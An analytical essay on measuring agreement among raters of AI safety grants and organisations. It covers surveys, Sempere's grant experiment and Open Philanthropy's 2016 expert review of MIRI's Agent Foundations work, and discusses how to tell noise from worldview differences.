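Raters may also disagree because their values differ. A rater who cares mainly about preventing extinction and one who cares equally about present-day harms could agree on every forecast and still score an organisation differently. Their conditional ratings wouldn't converge, whichever factual crux the funder chose. The funder would have to ask about values separately, and evidence about AI probably wouldn't settle the disagreement.

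Raters may also agree because they learned from the same people. Among the economists, Van Gunten and colleagues found that professors at "saltwater" universities such as Harvard and MIT leaned towards intervention more than those at "freshwater" universities such as Chicago. They detected no effect of where the economists had studied, which suggests that departments hire like-minded people more than they train them to think alike. However, with fewer than 50 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of graduate training. Economists who shared more co-authors also had more similar views, but people may choose collaborators who already agree with them, or come to agree by working together.

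Shared training can be the source of a shared worldview, but agreement is worth less if the raters are all deferring to one respected researcher. One way to check is to compare their agreement on organisations the researcher has publicly praised or criticised with their agreement on those the researcher has never mentioned. Raters who share a way of reasoning should agree about both groups, whereas deference should produce agreement mainly about the first.

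### Checking camps on new organisations

A funder who finds camps by searching through the scores can't use the same scores to show that the camps are real. Twelve raters can be split into two equal camps in 462 ways. If the funder ranks these splits by how much more the raters agree within camps than between them, 23 will be in the top 5%, even if every score is random. A funder who picks the best split and tests it as if they had chosen it beforehand will therefore always get a significant result.

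To solve this, the funder can identify the camps from one set of scores, record who is in each, and then check whether members still agree more with each other on organisations that weren't in that set. The economists' correlation of 0.85 between periods is close to a test of this kind, although a few questions appeared in both. The funder could also split a single round of scores in half at random, but this is a weaker test because a rater's mood that day could affect both halves.

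The new organisations also have to differ from the old ones and from each other. If the first set contained ten interpretability groups and the second contains ten more, raters who like interpretability will agree on both sets, and the funder will learn only that they share that preference. A shared worldview about prosaic methods should also predict scores for control, unlearning and theory groups.

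## What ratings of AI safety grants and priorities show

To separate rater noise from worldview disagreement, a funder needs several raters for each organisation, a second score from each rater, and a record of each rater's beliefs about the cruxes. Most published ratings of AI safety work have one of these features, and a few have two.

### One rater, two answers

The best evidence on how consistent individual raters are comes from a small experiment in 2022. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere asked six researchers to estimate how much good each of nine grants had done compared with the others. The grants ranged from $100,000 to more than $1.1 million, and the researchers gave their answers as 90% ranges, such as "1 to 10 times as valuable".

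The raters estimated the value of grants in two ways. First, they compared pairs of grants in an app, which calculated a value for each grant from their comparisons. Then they filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same kind and each reference grant with a year of Paul Christiano's work. In many cases, the two methods produced ranges that did not overlap for the same rater and grant.

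That should almost never happen. If two estimates have independent errors of the same size and well-calibrated 90% ranges, the ranges fail to overlap only when their midpoints are more than 3.29 standard deviations apart (1.645 on each side). The gap between the estimates has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of a single estimate, so it would have to exceed 3.29/1.41 = 2.33 of its own standard deviations, which happens about 2% of the time. Two estimates from the same person should fail to overlap even less often, because they draw on the same knowledge.

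Sempere thinks the ranges were generally too narrow. He also doesn't remember making clear whether participants should estimate a grant's value or its expected value, which differ greatly when payoffs are skewed. If value follows the lognormal curve that his software used, a range of 1 to 100 has a median of 10 but a mean of about 27. Someone who estimated the median with one method and the mean with the other would contradict themselves without changing their mind about the grant. Whatever the cause, this is rater noise, since few people would defend two ranges that don't overlap. A difference in worldview can't explain it, because the same person gave both answers within an hour or so.

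Sempere's own quick estimate for one grantee, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), rose about sixfold when he reworked it. He first multiplied a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030 by a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He then assumed that GovAI raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%, and concluded that it reduced existential risk by 0.081 percentage points. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges and changed his mind about one of them, he got 0.52 percentage points. The first figure also seems to contain a mistake. Multiplying 12%, 30% and 90% by a 5-point improvement gives 0.16 percentage points, and he appears to have halved this by also multiplying by the initial 50%.

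### Overlap between wide ranges

About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then gave new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among them. Sempere reports that the new ranges mostly agreed. For the first grant in his table, they were:

| Researcher | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 | 66 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 | 19 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 | 71 |
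| 5 | 23 to 233 | 73 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 | 60 |

All six ranges overlap, as Sempere points out, but only between 48 and 54. The midpoints are rough estimates, calculated as the square root of low times high, or as the simple average where the low end is negative. They suggest that four researchers gave the grant similar values and the other two valued it at a third or less of what those four did.

Overlap is weak evidence of agreement because a wide range overlaps with nearly any other. The range from 0.1 to 1,000 would also have overlapped with a colleague's range of 0.2 to 0.5. Researchers who are less certain give wider ranges, so measuring agreement by overlap makes them appear to agree more. A funder has to choose an amount of money, so it needs to know how far apart the central estimates are and whether the raters ranked the grants in the same order.

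It's also hard to say how much the discussion changed. Sempere's table from before the discussion shows means and the one from afterwards shows medians, so the numbers could differ even if nobody changed their mind. One participant only read the notes, and another had used only one of the two initial methods. All of them had received Sempere's summaries of the grants, which he admits contained some opinion and may have anchored them. He considers the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy, and suggests having a separate group value the same grants. The mock NIH panels support this suggestion, because discussion brought the members of each panel closer together without making different panels agree.

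Many of the researchers attributed most of the total value to a single grant, and they widely considered some other grants close to worthless. Before the discussion, one researcher attributed 71% of the value to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, 3.3 times as much as to the second-highest grant. When estimates are this skewed, the choice of the top grant matters more than all the other judgements together. The researchers also disagreed about whether some grants had done harm. Different beliefs could explain this disagreement, but nobody recorded the researchers' beliefs.

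### Opinions that hang together

A larger survey gives some evidence that raters' answers aren't just noise. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (about 2024) describes a survey by the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, how they valued different goods. They measured value in extra technical alignment researchers from a training programme such as MATS, so a respondent might say that one new AI journalist was worth two such researchers. Alexander received 61 responses and kept 50, mostly rejecting people who had failed a comprehension question.

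The median respondent considered a researcher worth as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, though answers varied widely. Commenters calculated from some of the other medians that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about $8.1 million, 13 technical AI academics, or 32.5 good makers of explanatory videos. One commenter found this far too pessimistic about policy. Another thought the government's competence on AI risk was so close to zero that the videos would easily improve it by 5%, and added that almost any clarification would wildly change the answer. Some of the spread must therefore come from different readings of the question. The same goes for the phrase "an exceptional technical researcher", which one commenter said could describe people whose impact differs by a factor of 10,000.

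Alexander tried separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, and weighting respondents by their experience, reputation and his own trust in them. Neither changed the results enough to interest him. This suggests that the averages don't depend much on who counts as an expert, but it doesn't rule out camps, because weighting by experience can't reveal camps if experienced people are spread evenly across them. In the two-camp table, where raters 1 and 2 favour A and B and raters 3 and 4 favour C and D, doubling the weight of raters 1 and 3 leaves every organisation with an average of 5.

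A commenter reanalysed the data without two questions that Alexander had added partway through, and found that support for policy work and think tanks tended to go together, as did support for outreach and support for technical work. The details varied with the method, but the broad pattern appeared in several analyses. If respondents had picked numbers at random, valuing one think tank highly would not have predicted how they valued other policy work.

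The unit of measurement could explain part of the pattern. If two people agree about everything except that one considers a technical researcher half as valuable, that person's answers will all be twice as high. This would make every item correlate with every other, much as leniency does when raters use a points scale. It wouldn't alone produce three separate groups of items, so the respondents probably have lasting preferences for kinds of work. Those preferences could follow from beliefs about whether alignment is hard or policy can delay AI, or from familiarity with one kind of work. Alexander's survey didn't ask about cruxes, but he published the raw data without names, so anyone can repeat the reanalysis or test whether respondents form groups too.

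### Timelines and money for misaligned AI

One survey did ask about a crux as well as priorities. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, and 59 allowed their answers to be published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Their median estimate of the year by which there is a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

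Respondents then said whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for AI takeover by misaligned systems was −0.14. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for it, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards fewer, so the near-neutral average describes neither group well.

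A worldview difference should look like this in data, because the ratings vary with a belief the respondents stated. But the evidence is limited. Respondents answered only once, so it is unknown how many would have answered differently a week later. They also rated several problems, so if the organisers noticed the split only after looking through the answers, it is more likely to be due to chance than if they had predicted it.

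The definition of AGI may have put some respondents in the wrong group. Several said that including physical jobs made their AGI forecasts later. Someone who expected AI to do all desk work by 2030 but robots to take until 2036 would have counted as having long timelines. Such errors usually shrink a difference between groups rather than create one, so the real difference could be larger.

It isn't clear why long timelines would make someone want less work on misaligned AI. People who expect AGI later may consider it less dangerous, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between AGI dates and estimates of existential risk was −0.25, which means the two share about 6% of their variance. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. Estimates of overall risk are therefore probably too weakly correlated with timelines to explain much of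 the split. However, the risk question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, so it may have missed a closer link between timelines and fear of misaligned AI in particular.

Some of the disagreement here may also have come from the question's wording. A critic pointed out that one respondent could assume the field is growing and answer "more" for every problem, while another could assume a fixed budget, where an increase for one problem means a cut for others. Two people with the same beliefs would then give different scores. If respondents assumed a fixed budget, a slightly negative average for one of the best-funded problems would also be unsurprising.

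### Scores at both ends of the scale

The *Expert Survey* of research priorities shows which technical areas divide the people who work on them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of 515 invited researchers rated areas for importance and tractability on five-point scales. For importance, they said how far they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The 105 areas received 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 each, and 76 had enough ratings to analyse.

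Ratings varied most for building verifiable and robust AI architectures (combined variance 2.80), followed by attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks through feature and circuit analysis (2.56) and data centre security (2.21). Experts agreed most about evaluations, monitoring and detection. For example, the variance was 0.29 for detecting a model's hidden or unmeasured capabilities.

Variance alone doesn't show whether opinions were scattered or split. But scores were whole numbers from 1 to 5, and so few people rated each area that the average, the variance and the number of raters nearly determine the individual scores:

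| Area and question | Raters | Scores that fit the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable architectures, tractability | 12 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Verifiable architectures, importance | 12 | 1, 1, 2, 4, 4 and seven 5s; or 1, 2, 2, 2 and eight 5s |
| Feature and circuit analysis, importance | 7 | 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5; or 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Hidden capabilities, tractability | 16 | Twelve 4s and four 5s |

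No rater chose the middle of the scale for the importance of the two most divisive areas. Most gave a 4 or 5, and a minority gave a 1 or 2. Small random errors around a shared opinion would have produced mostly 3s and 4s. The pattern fits better with a crux, an underlying question on which the raters disagree. For reverse-engineering, an obvious candidate is whether anyone will ever understand a whole network well enough to make it safer.

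The interpretability scores are also evidence against general carelessness among the raters. Eight people rated the importance of validating and applying interpretability methods, and their scores had a variance of 0.55, compared with 2.95 for feature and circuit analysis. Respondents chose a broad category and then rated the areas within it, so many of the same people probably answered both questions. They seem to agree that someone should test whether interpretability is useful, but disagree about one of its main programmes.

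The widest splits between raters may be due to chance. If people picked numbers from 1 to 5 at random, the expected variance would be 2, and with 12 raters or fewer, some areas would come out well above that. Singling out the highest variance among 76 areas makes a chance split more likely. The scale also creates some of the agreement. Nine people rated the importance of monitoring AI agents at 4.67 on average, and with an average that high, their variance could not have exceeded 1.0. This limit partly explains the survey's finding that promising areas tend to have strong consensus.

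The tables also don't show whether the same people gave verifiable architectures a 1 for both importance and tractability, or how those people rated other areas, so readers can't check whether the low scores come from a group with a shared worldview. Raters may also have interpreted the broad phrase "verifiable and robust architectures" differently. Some may have been thinking of mathematical proofs about a superintelligence, and others of small improvements to existing networks.

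### Risk, usefulness and pay

The survey left out governance, where grantmakers may disagree more. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said in an online Q&A that managers seemed to disagree more about grants with a less direct route to impact than technical research, such as outreach, forecasting and some governance work. A less direct route has more steps about which raters can hold different views or make mistakes, so this observation is consistent with both worldview disagreement and noise.

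Another manager gave a more specific list of controversial grants. Some research projects excited one or a few managers, while other managers thought the projects would be useless for saving the world even if they went well. Sometimes no manager was convinced by a project's own logic, but the applicant had done good work before or had endorsements from people who had, and managers weighed this differently. These are differences in worldview or in how to treat evidence, and the managers could presumably defend them.

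Other grants divided the managers because they could do a lot of good or a lot of harm, for instance because the applicant had worrying traits or wanted to work in a sensitive area. Two managers can agree on the chances of both and still disagree about how to weigh them. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mental health, where experts rating AI responses disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. It attributes this to different tolerance of risk and different views on how directive an AI should be. The gap was small, though, with scores for responses that might support suicidal thinking lying 0.60 points from the average, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Evaluation guidelines are less prescriptive for ADHD, so looser guidelines don't seem to explain the extra disagreement about suicide and self-harm.

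The managers also disagreed about pay. The fund usually offered 70% of what a grantee could earn elsewhere, which for a graduate student could be far above the academic norm. Paying that much might look strange to universities and cost a lot, but paying the academic rate would treat students worse than other grantees who might be doing less valuable work. A manager who thought highly of the research could still give the grant a lower score because of the pay. Anyone who saw only the scores would take this for doubt about the project, when it had nothing to do with the manager's views on the future of AI.

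These are the managers' recollections, and they don't include a count of how often each dispute arose. People are also more likely to remember a long argument about whether a project was worthwhile than a two-point difference caused by a hurried reading. The account shows that worldview disagreements occur inside a fund, but not how much of the variance in its scores they cause.

### Repeated rounds

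Two newer projects have collected expert ratings more than once, though of companies and risks rather than safety organisations. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine AI companies, from Anthropic (C+) to Mistral (F). This fourth edition had nearly the same panel as the third and shared 35 of its 37 indicators with it, so the institute has something close to repeated scores by the same people. It keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so outsiders can't calculate how well the experts agreed with each other or with their own earlier grades. The companies themselves also changed between editions, so a different grade could reflect a new policy rather than rater noise.

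Even a high ICC for the index would be weak evidence of agreement on grant panels. The nine companies range from ones with detailed published safety plans to ones with none, and raters agree more easily when the items differ so much. The experts graded only the domains in which they had relevant expertise. They could also weight the indicators as they saw fit, so two experts could accept every fact on the grading sheet and still give different grades. Six of the nine companies got an F on existential safety, which leaves little difference between those six for raters to agree about.

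Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw their peers' ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but the changes aren't a reliable measure of noise, because some experts may have changed their ratings to conform.

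The study also included a form of conditional rating. Experts estimated the harm from each risk over five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and again if they adopted practical safeguards. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without the safeguards, but only five a chance above 10% with them. An analyst could use the public data to check whether experts who disagree about the harm without safeguards disagree less about the harm with them. If so, part of their disagreement would be about whether anyone will adopt safeguards.

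A badly fitting question can produce noise. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems by adapting a severity scale written for human rights. The experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement of the risk's importance.

### Who gets asked

A panel's ratings can only reflect worldviews that its members hold. The critics of the February 2026 survey argued that the summit had mostly invited people from one intellectual cluster, connected with effective altruism and a few of its offices. One guessed this cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups outside it, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning and people at Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and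 a half of the five groups on that list were decently represented.

The critics also suspected that the summit had influenced the answers. The organisers' reading list included some widely read memos that argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power. That problem then got the highest average in the survey, +0.78, with 43 of the 59 respondents wanting more resources for it. One organiser accepted that the invitations favoured people focused on existential risk and that some respondents had read the memos first. But the organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, that many people had thought about these questions before, and that many had probably answered before reading anything.

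The dispute gives more reason to doubt the survey's consensus on seizures of power than its split over misaligned AI between people with short and long timelines. Choosing like-minded people and giving them the same reading would tend to create agreement, but it would not obviously create that split. If anything, a broader group would probably have shown larger divisions.

Similar selection affects the other ratings. Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted. The AI Safety Index panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted, share serious concerns about advanced AI. The *Expert Survey* was more selective still, inviting researchers who had written leading papers in each area and encouraging them to rate only areas they knew. Someone who thinks reverse-engineering neural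 networks is hopeless probably hasn't chosen a career in it, and so had little chance to give it a 1. That makes the split among the seven who did rate it more striking. But the survey can't show how interpretability researchers and theorists rate each other's work, which a funder dividing one budget between them needs to know.

Recent polls of alignment researchers ask about controversial beliefs but collect no scores for organisations. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* describes putting the questions to a panel of 15 researchers as well as to the public. A commenter on *What is the alignment community thinking*, which reported results from such polls, objected that close to half of the "core researchers" worked on nonhuman wellbeing or astronomical suffering, a far larger share than in the field as a whole. The organisers agreed that their panel leaned that way, so the results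 may record the panel's views accurately but be a poor guide to how common those views are in the field.

### The missing combination

| Ratings | What people rated | Raters | Same items rated again? | Beliefs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 9 grants | 6 | Yes, by two methods and after discussion | None |
| Alexander's survey | Kinds of people and projects | 50 | No | None |
| February 2026 summit | Problems and fields | 59 | No | AGI dates and overall risk |
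| *Expert Survey* | 105 research areas | 5.2 per area | No | None |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | Up to 7 | Yes, but individual grades are secret | None |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks | 272 in all | Yes, after seeing others' answers | Forecasts under two scenarios |

None of these studies combines many raters per safety organisation with repeated independent scores and recorded cruxes. Sempere's experiment is the only one that directly shows noise within a single rater's scores, and the summit survey is the only one that links a crux to a priority. The two involved different people, questions and scales, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how much of a typical disagreement comes from worldview and how much from noise.

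Funders could measure their raters' beliefs better by borrowing existing forecasting questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a standing panel answered its ninth round of questions in May and June 2026, often giving separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications on a common scale for years, often with more than one score per application. If the managers also stated their views on the main cruxes, the fund's records might supply ratings to compare with those beliefs.

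A new study could be small. Sempere's participants each spent two to three hours on nine grants, including the discussion. Twelve raters doing the same work twice would need 48 to 72 hours in total, and twelve is enough for a permutation test to detect two evenly matched camps. Nine grants would still give only a rough estimate of the ICC, so the funder would do better to have the raters score more grants instead of holding a discussion.

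## The 2016 expert review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had twelve experts review work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It published nine of the reviews, which are still the fullest public record of experts assessing a single AI safety agenda. Because the reviewers explained their verdicts, readers can look for rater noise and worldview disagreement in the arguments as well as in the ratings.

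The agenda, called Agent Foundations, had been MIRI's main focus since 2013. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as learning to design agents that reason well and behave as intended, even in situations their programmers didn't foresee. Much of the work dealt with logical uncertainty. For example, nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi, so it seems sensible to assign a one in ten chance that it is a 7. But standard probability theory requires a probability of 0 or 1, because mathematics already fixes the answer. Another topic was how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself. A program that replaces itself with a new version might first have to prove that the new version is safe, but Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove about itself.

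### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months for review. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, because the funder wanted to know what one more researcher might contribute. The review therefore partly assessed the case for the next grant rather than the agenda as a whole.

Each of the four written papers was reviewed by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers for the papers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, a method called logical induction, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. He and two colleagues then met the advisors for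 a day to discuss it all.

Open Philanthropy asked the outsiders and the advisors different questions, according to an email it sent that Soares (2016) reprinted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. It asked the outsiders to judge the quality of the arguments, how new and difficult the results were, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning. It asked the advisors how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.

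### Quality and relevance

On quality, Open Philanthropy reports that both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five outside reviews and four by advisors:

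| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisors, on promise for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reference in a theorem prover | An important milestone | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| Probabilities for mathematical claims ("Inductive Coherence") | One not interested in the results, one "not extremely impressed" | Less promising than usual, or slightly better |
| Prediction when answers arrive late ("Asymptotic Convergence") | One found gaps in the proofs, one thought it added very little | Less promising than usual, or slightly better |

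The fourth paper, an unfinished draft, got very mixed reviews that Open Philanthropy did not publish.

On relevance, the advisors generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing risk. Some thought a solution would help but would be hard to reach. They agreed strongly on one point, which was that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. (Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

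That verdict is close to a conditional rating, which can help test whether a disagreement comes from a crux. The advisors agreed once they assumed when and how AI would arrive, although some thought that versions of the research could have significant value overall. But Open Philanthropy published no matching verdict for a world in which AI arrives later or by another route, so readers can't tell whether the advisors differed about how likely that world was or about how much the agenda would help there.

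### A prediction of unimpressed reviewers

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, what he expected. MIRI predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for.

If that was right, the bad reviews were weak evidence, because good work would probably have got them too. Soares gave a 20% chance that outsiders would call "Inductive Coherence" good, which left 80% for "meh" or "bad". He believed the paper was real progress, so take 80% as the chance of an unimpressed review if it was. Suppose the chance is 95% if it wasn't. A funder who starts out at 50% on whether MIRI has made progress should then, after one unimpressed review, move to

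0.8 / (0.8 + 0.95) ≈ 0.46

A favourable review would have raised the figure much more:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8

A funder doesn't have to accept Soares's 80%, though. If good work would impress an outsider half the time, one unimpressed review lowers the figure to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or about 0.34. The success of the prediction doesn't help decide between these numbers, since researchers doing poor work can also correctly predict that experts won't like it.

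Soares was more hopeful about the advisors, giving a 45% chance that they would call "Inductive Coherence" good progress by MIRI's own standards. On that estimate, the funder should lower its figure to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.95), or about 0.37, after hearing from an unimpressed advisor. So even on Soares's own numbers, the advisors' opinions of MIRI's progress deserved more weight than the outsiders'.

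Some of his predictions were also wrong. He gave the theorem-prover paper only a 10% chance of a good outside reception, but its one outside reviewer admired it. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. One outside reviewer wrote that gaps in the proofs left its validity unestablished, but suspected that MIRI could fix them. MIRI later posted clarifications. The reviewers therefore distinguished between papers rather than dismissing everything from MIRI. Even a predictable bad review can also identify a real gap in a proof.

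### The grants of 2016, 2017 and 2019

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that MIRI's research agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but still recommended $500,000 for one year.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and if MIRI turned out to be right, few other funders were likely to have supported it. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how hard safety would be, and wanted some people in the field to study how standard approaches could fail. It gave MIRI credit for having written in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, and wanted to compensate MIRI's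 staff for the time they had spent on the review.

The amount is a poor measure of what the experts thought. Open Philanthropy felt it could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one it thought would most accurately signal its attitude.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as its 2016 grant. It attributes the increase largely to one very positive review of logical induction, by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and considered outstanding in the field. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisors' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, and the new review mainly strengthened the case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely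 valuable".

One enthusiastic reviewer out of 13 could be due to chance. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of being enthusiastic regardless of the work's merits, there would be about a 75% chance of at least one enthusiast among the 13. But the new reviewer judged a different result, which MIRI considered much more significant than the papers the outsiders had read. If Soares was right that praise was unlikely even for good work, the positive review also deserved more weight than any single negative review.

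Open Philanthropy used a different process for the next grant, in February 2019. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), the aggregated judgments of a committee determined the amount, which was $2,652,500 over two years, including a later addition. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as it had before. In 2020, it recommended a further $7,703,750.

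### Noise, worldview or expertise

The reviews might reflect noise, the reviewers' worldviews or gaps in their expertise, and the explanation may be different for their judgments of quality than for their judgments of relevance.

Some of the disagreements look like rater noise, because beliefs about the future of AI can't explain them. One outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in a month or two. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive them in a day or two. The first reviewer also pointed to earlier research that allowed for unbounded delays, while the second didn't know of any.

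Noise is a worse explanation for the overall verdict. Both outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" objected that its method would take far too long to run, and neither was convinced it would help anyone assign probabilities in practice. None of the four published advisor reviews called a paper more promising than typical safety work, though large random errors would probably have produced at least one enthusiastic review. Still, each paper had at most four written reviews and nobody reviewed the same paper twice, so the noise can't be estimated properly.

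Worldview explains more of the doubt about relevance, because the advisors' reasons were largely forecasts. Both advisors who reviewed the theorem-prover paper thought that future AI systems probably wouldn't run into the problem it addressed, but they disagreed about how valuable the work would be if such systems did. One thought that, given the work's assumptions, the case for it was significantly stronger than the case for some other safety research, and rated it about as promising as that research overall. The other thought that even in a world with theorem-proving AI, there would be easier solutions and more time to find them.

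Soares accepted much of the forecast. He too thought advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and said MIRI used logic because it was the best tool available for studying reasoning under limited computation. He guessed that the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought that using basic research to influence which kind of AI came first would be easier than the advisors believed. The published reviews give no probabilities for either question, so they can't confirm his guess.

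The four advisors were also not independent of one another. According to MIRI (2016), all four had recently co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on which Open Philanthropy hoped to fund further work. If they shared a worldview, their agreement about MIRI's relevance is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent advisors. The review had no advisor who shared MIRI's views to compare them with.

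Worldview explains the verdict on quality less well. Most of the outside reviewers were unimpressed even though Open Philanthropy hadn't asked them about AI risk. Soares agreed with nearly all of the harshest review of "Asymptotic Convergence", and wrote that neither that paper nor "Inductive Coherence" was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the fact that the simple methods in the two papers didn't fit together, and that trying to combine them had led to logical induction. Reviewers who judged one paper at a time had little chance of seeing that.

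The theorem-prover paper is the best evidence that expertise mattered. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding an outside reviewer for it, and the one it found estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. That reviewer was the most positive of the nine, while both advisors said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical side. Among the advisors, Christiano had thought about the subject the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply. Another advisor thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood "Inductive Coherence".

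But expertise didn't always make reviewers more favorable. The outsider who found the gaps in "Asymptotic Convergence" knew the literature on delayed feedback well and wrote one of the most critical reviews. This reviewer may have missed something, since Soares replied that the paper already explained why the simpler method the reviewer recommended would fail. Open Philanthropy also remained unconvinced after Dewey's 100 hours. Christiano is only one person, and he had worked with MIRI before. People also tend to spend longer on problems they find promising, so his optimism may have come before his expertise.

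### What became of the agenda

MIRI gave up on Agent Foundations for a reason similar to the advisors' conditional verdict. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that as AI advanced, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. The researchers planned to continue independently, but in August one of them, Abram Demski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had not yet found any money.

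The advisors' 20-year period ends in 2036, and their condition will probably be met, since the AI Futures Project now expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027. That makes their conditional verdict more important, but it doesn't show that they were right to prefer other technical research. MIRI's leaders have changed their minds about how much time is left, but not about how hard alignment is, and still don't expect prosaic methods to work. They now campaign to stop the development of superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a giveaway of 1,000 copies. In October 2026, *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, believes advanced AI could cause human extinction within the next decade.

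## Averaging and weighting ratings that cluster

The four advisors who judged MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy had written a paper together, and none of them shared MIRI's outlook. Advisors with other views might well have produced a very different average score. Averaging is still the obvious way to turn several scores into one decision, and the Long-Term Future Fund did it for years. How well averaging works depends on the kind of errors the raters make.

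### When errors cancel

Averaging can make judgments much more accurate. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a 1924 experiment in which 200 people ranked ten items by weight. Individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, but averaging the rankings raised the correlation to 0.94. Forecasts of world events benefit too. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on the 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

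For errors to cancel in an average, raters' beliefs must be independent and centred on the truth, as *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) states. Grant scores must also meet a third condition, that a 4 means roughly the same thing to every rater. All three conditions can fail when raters fall into camps.

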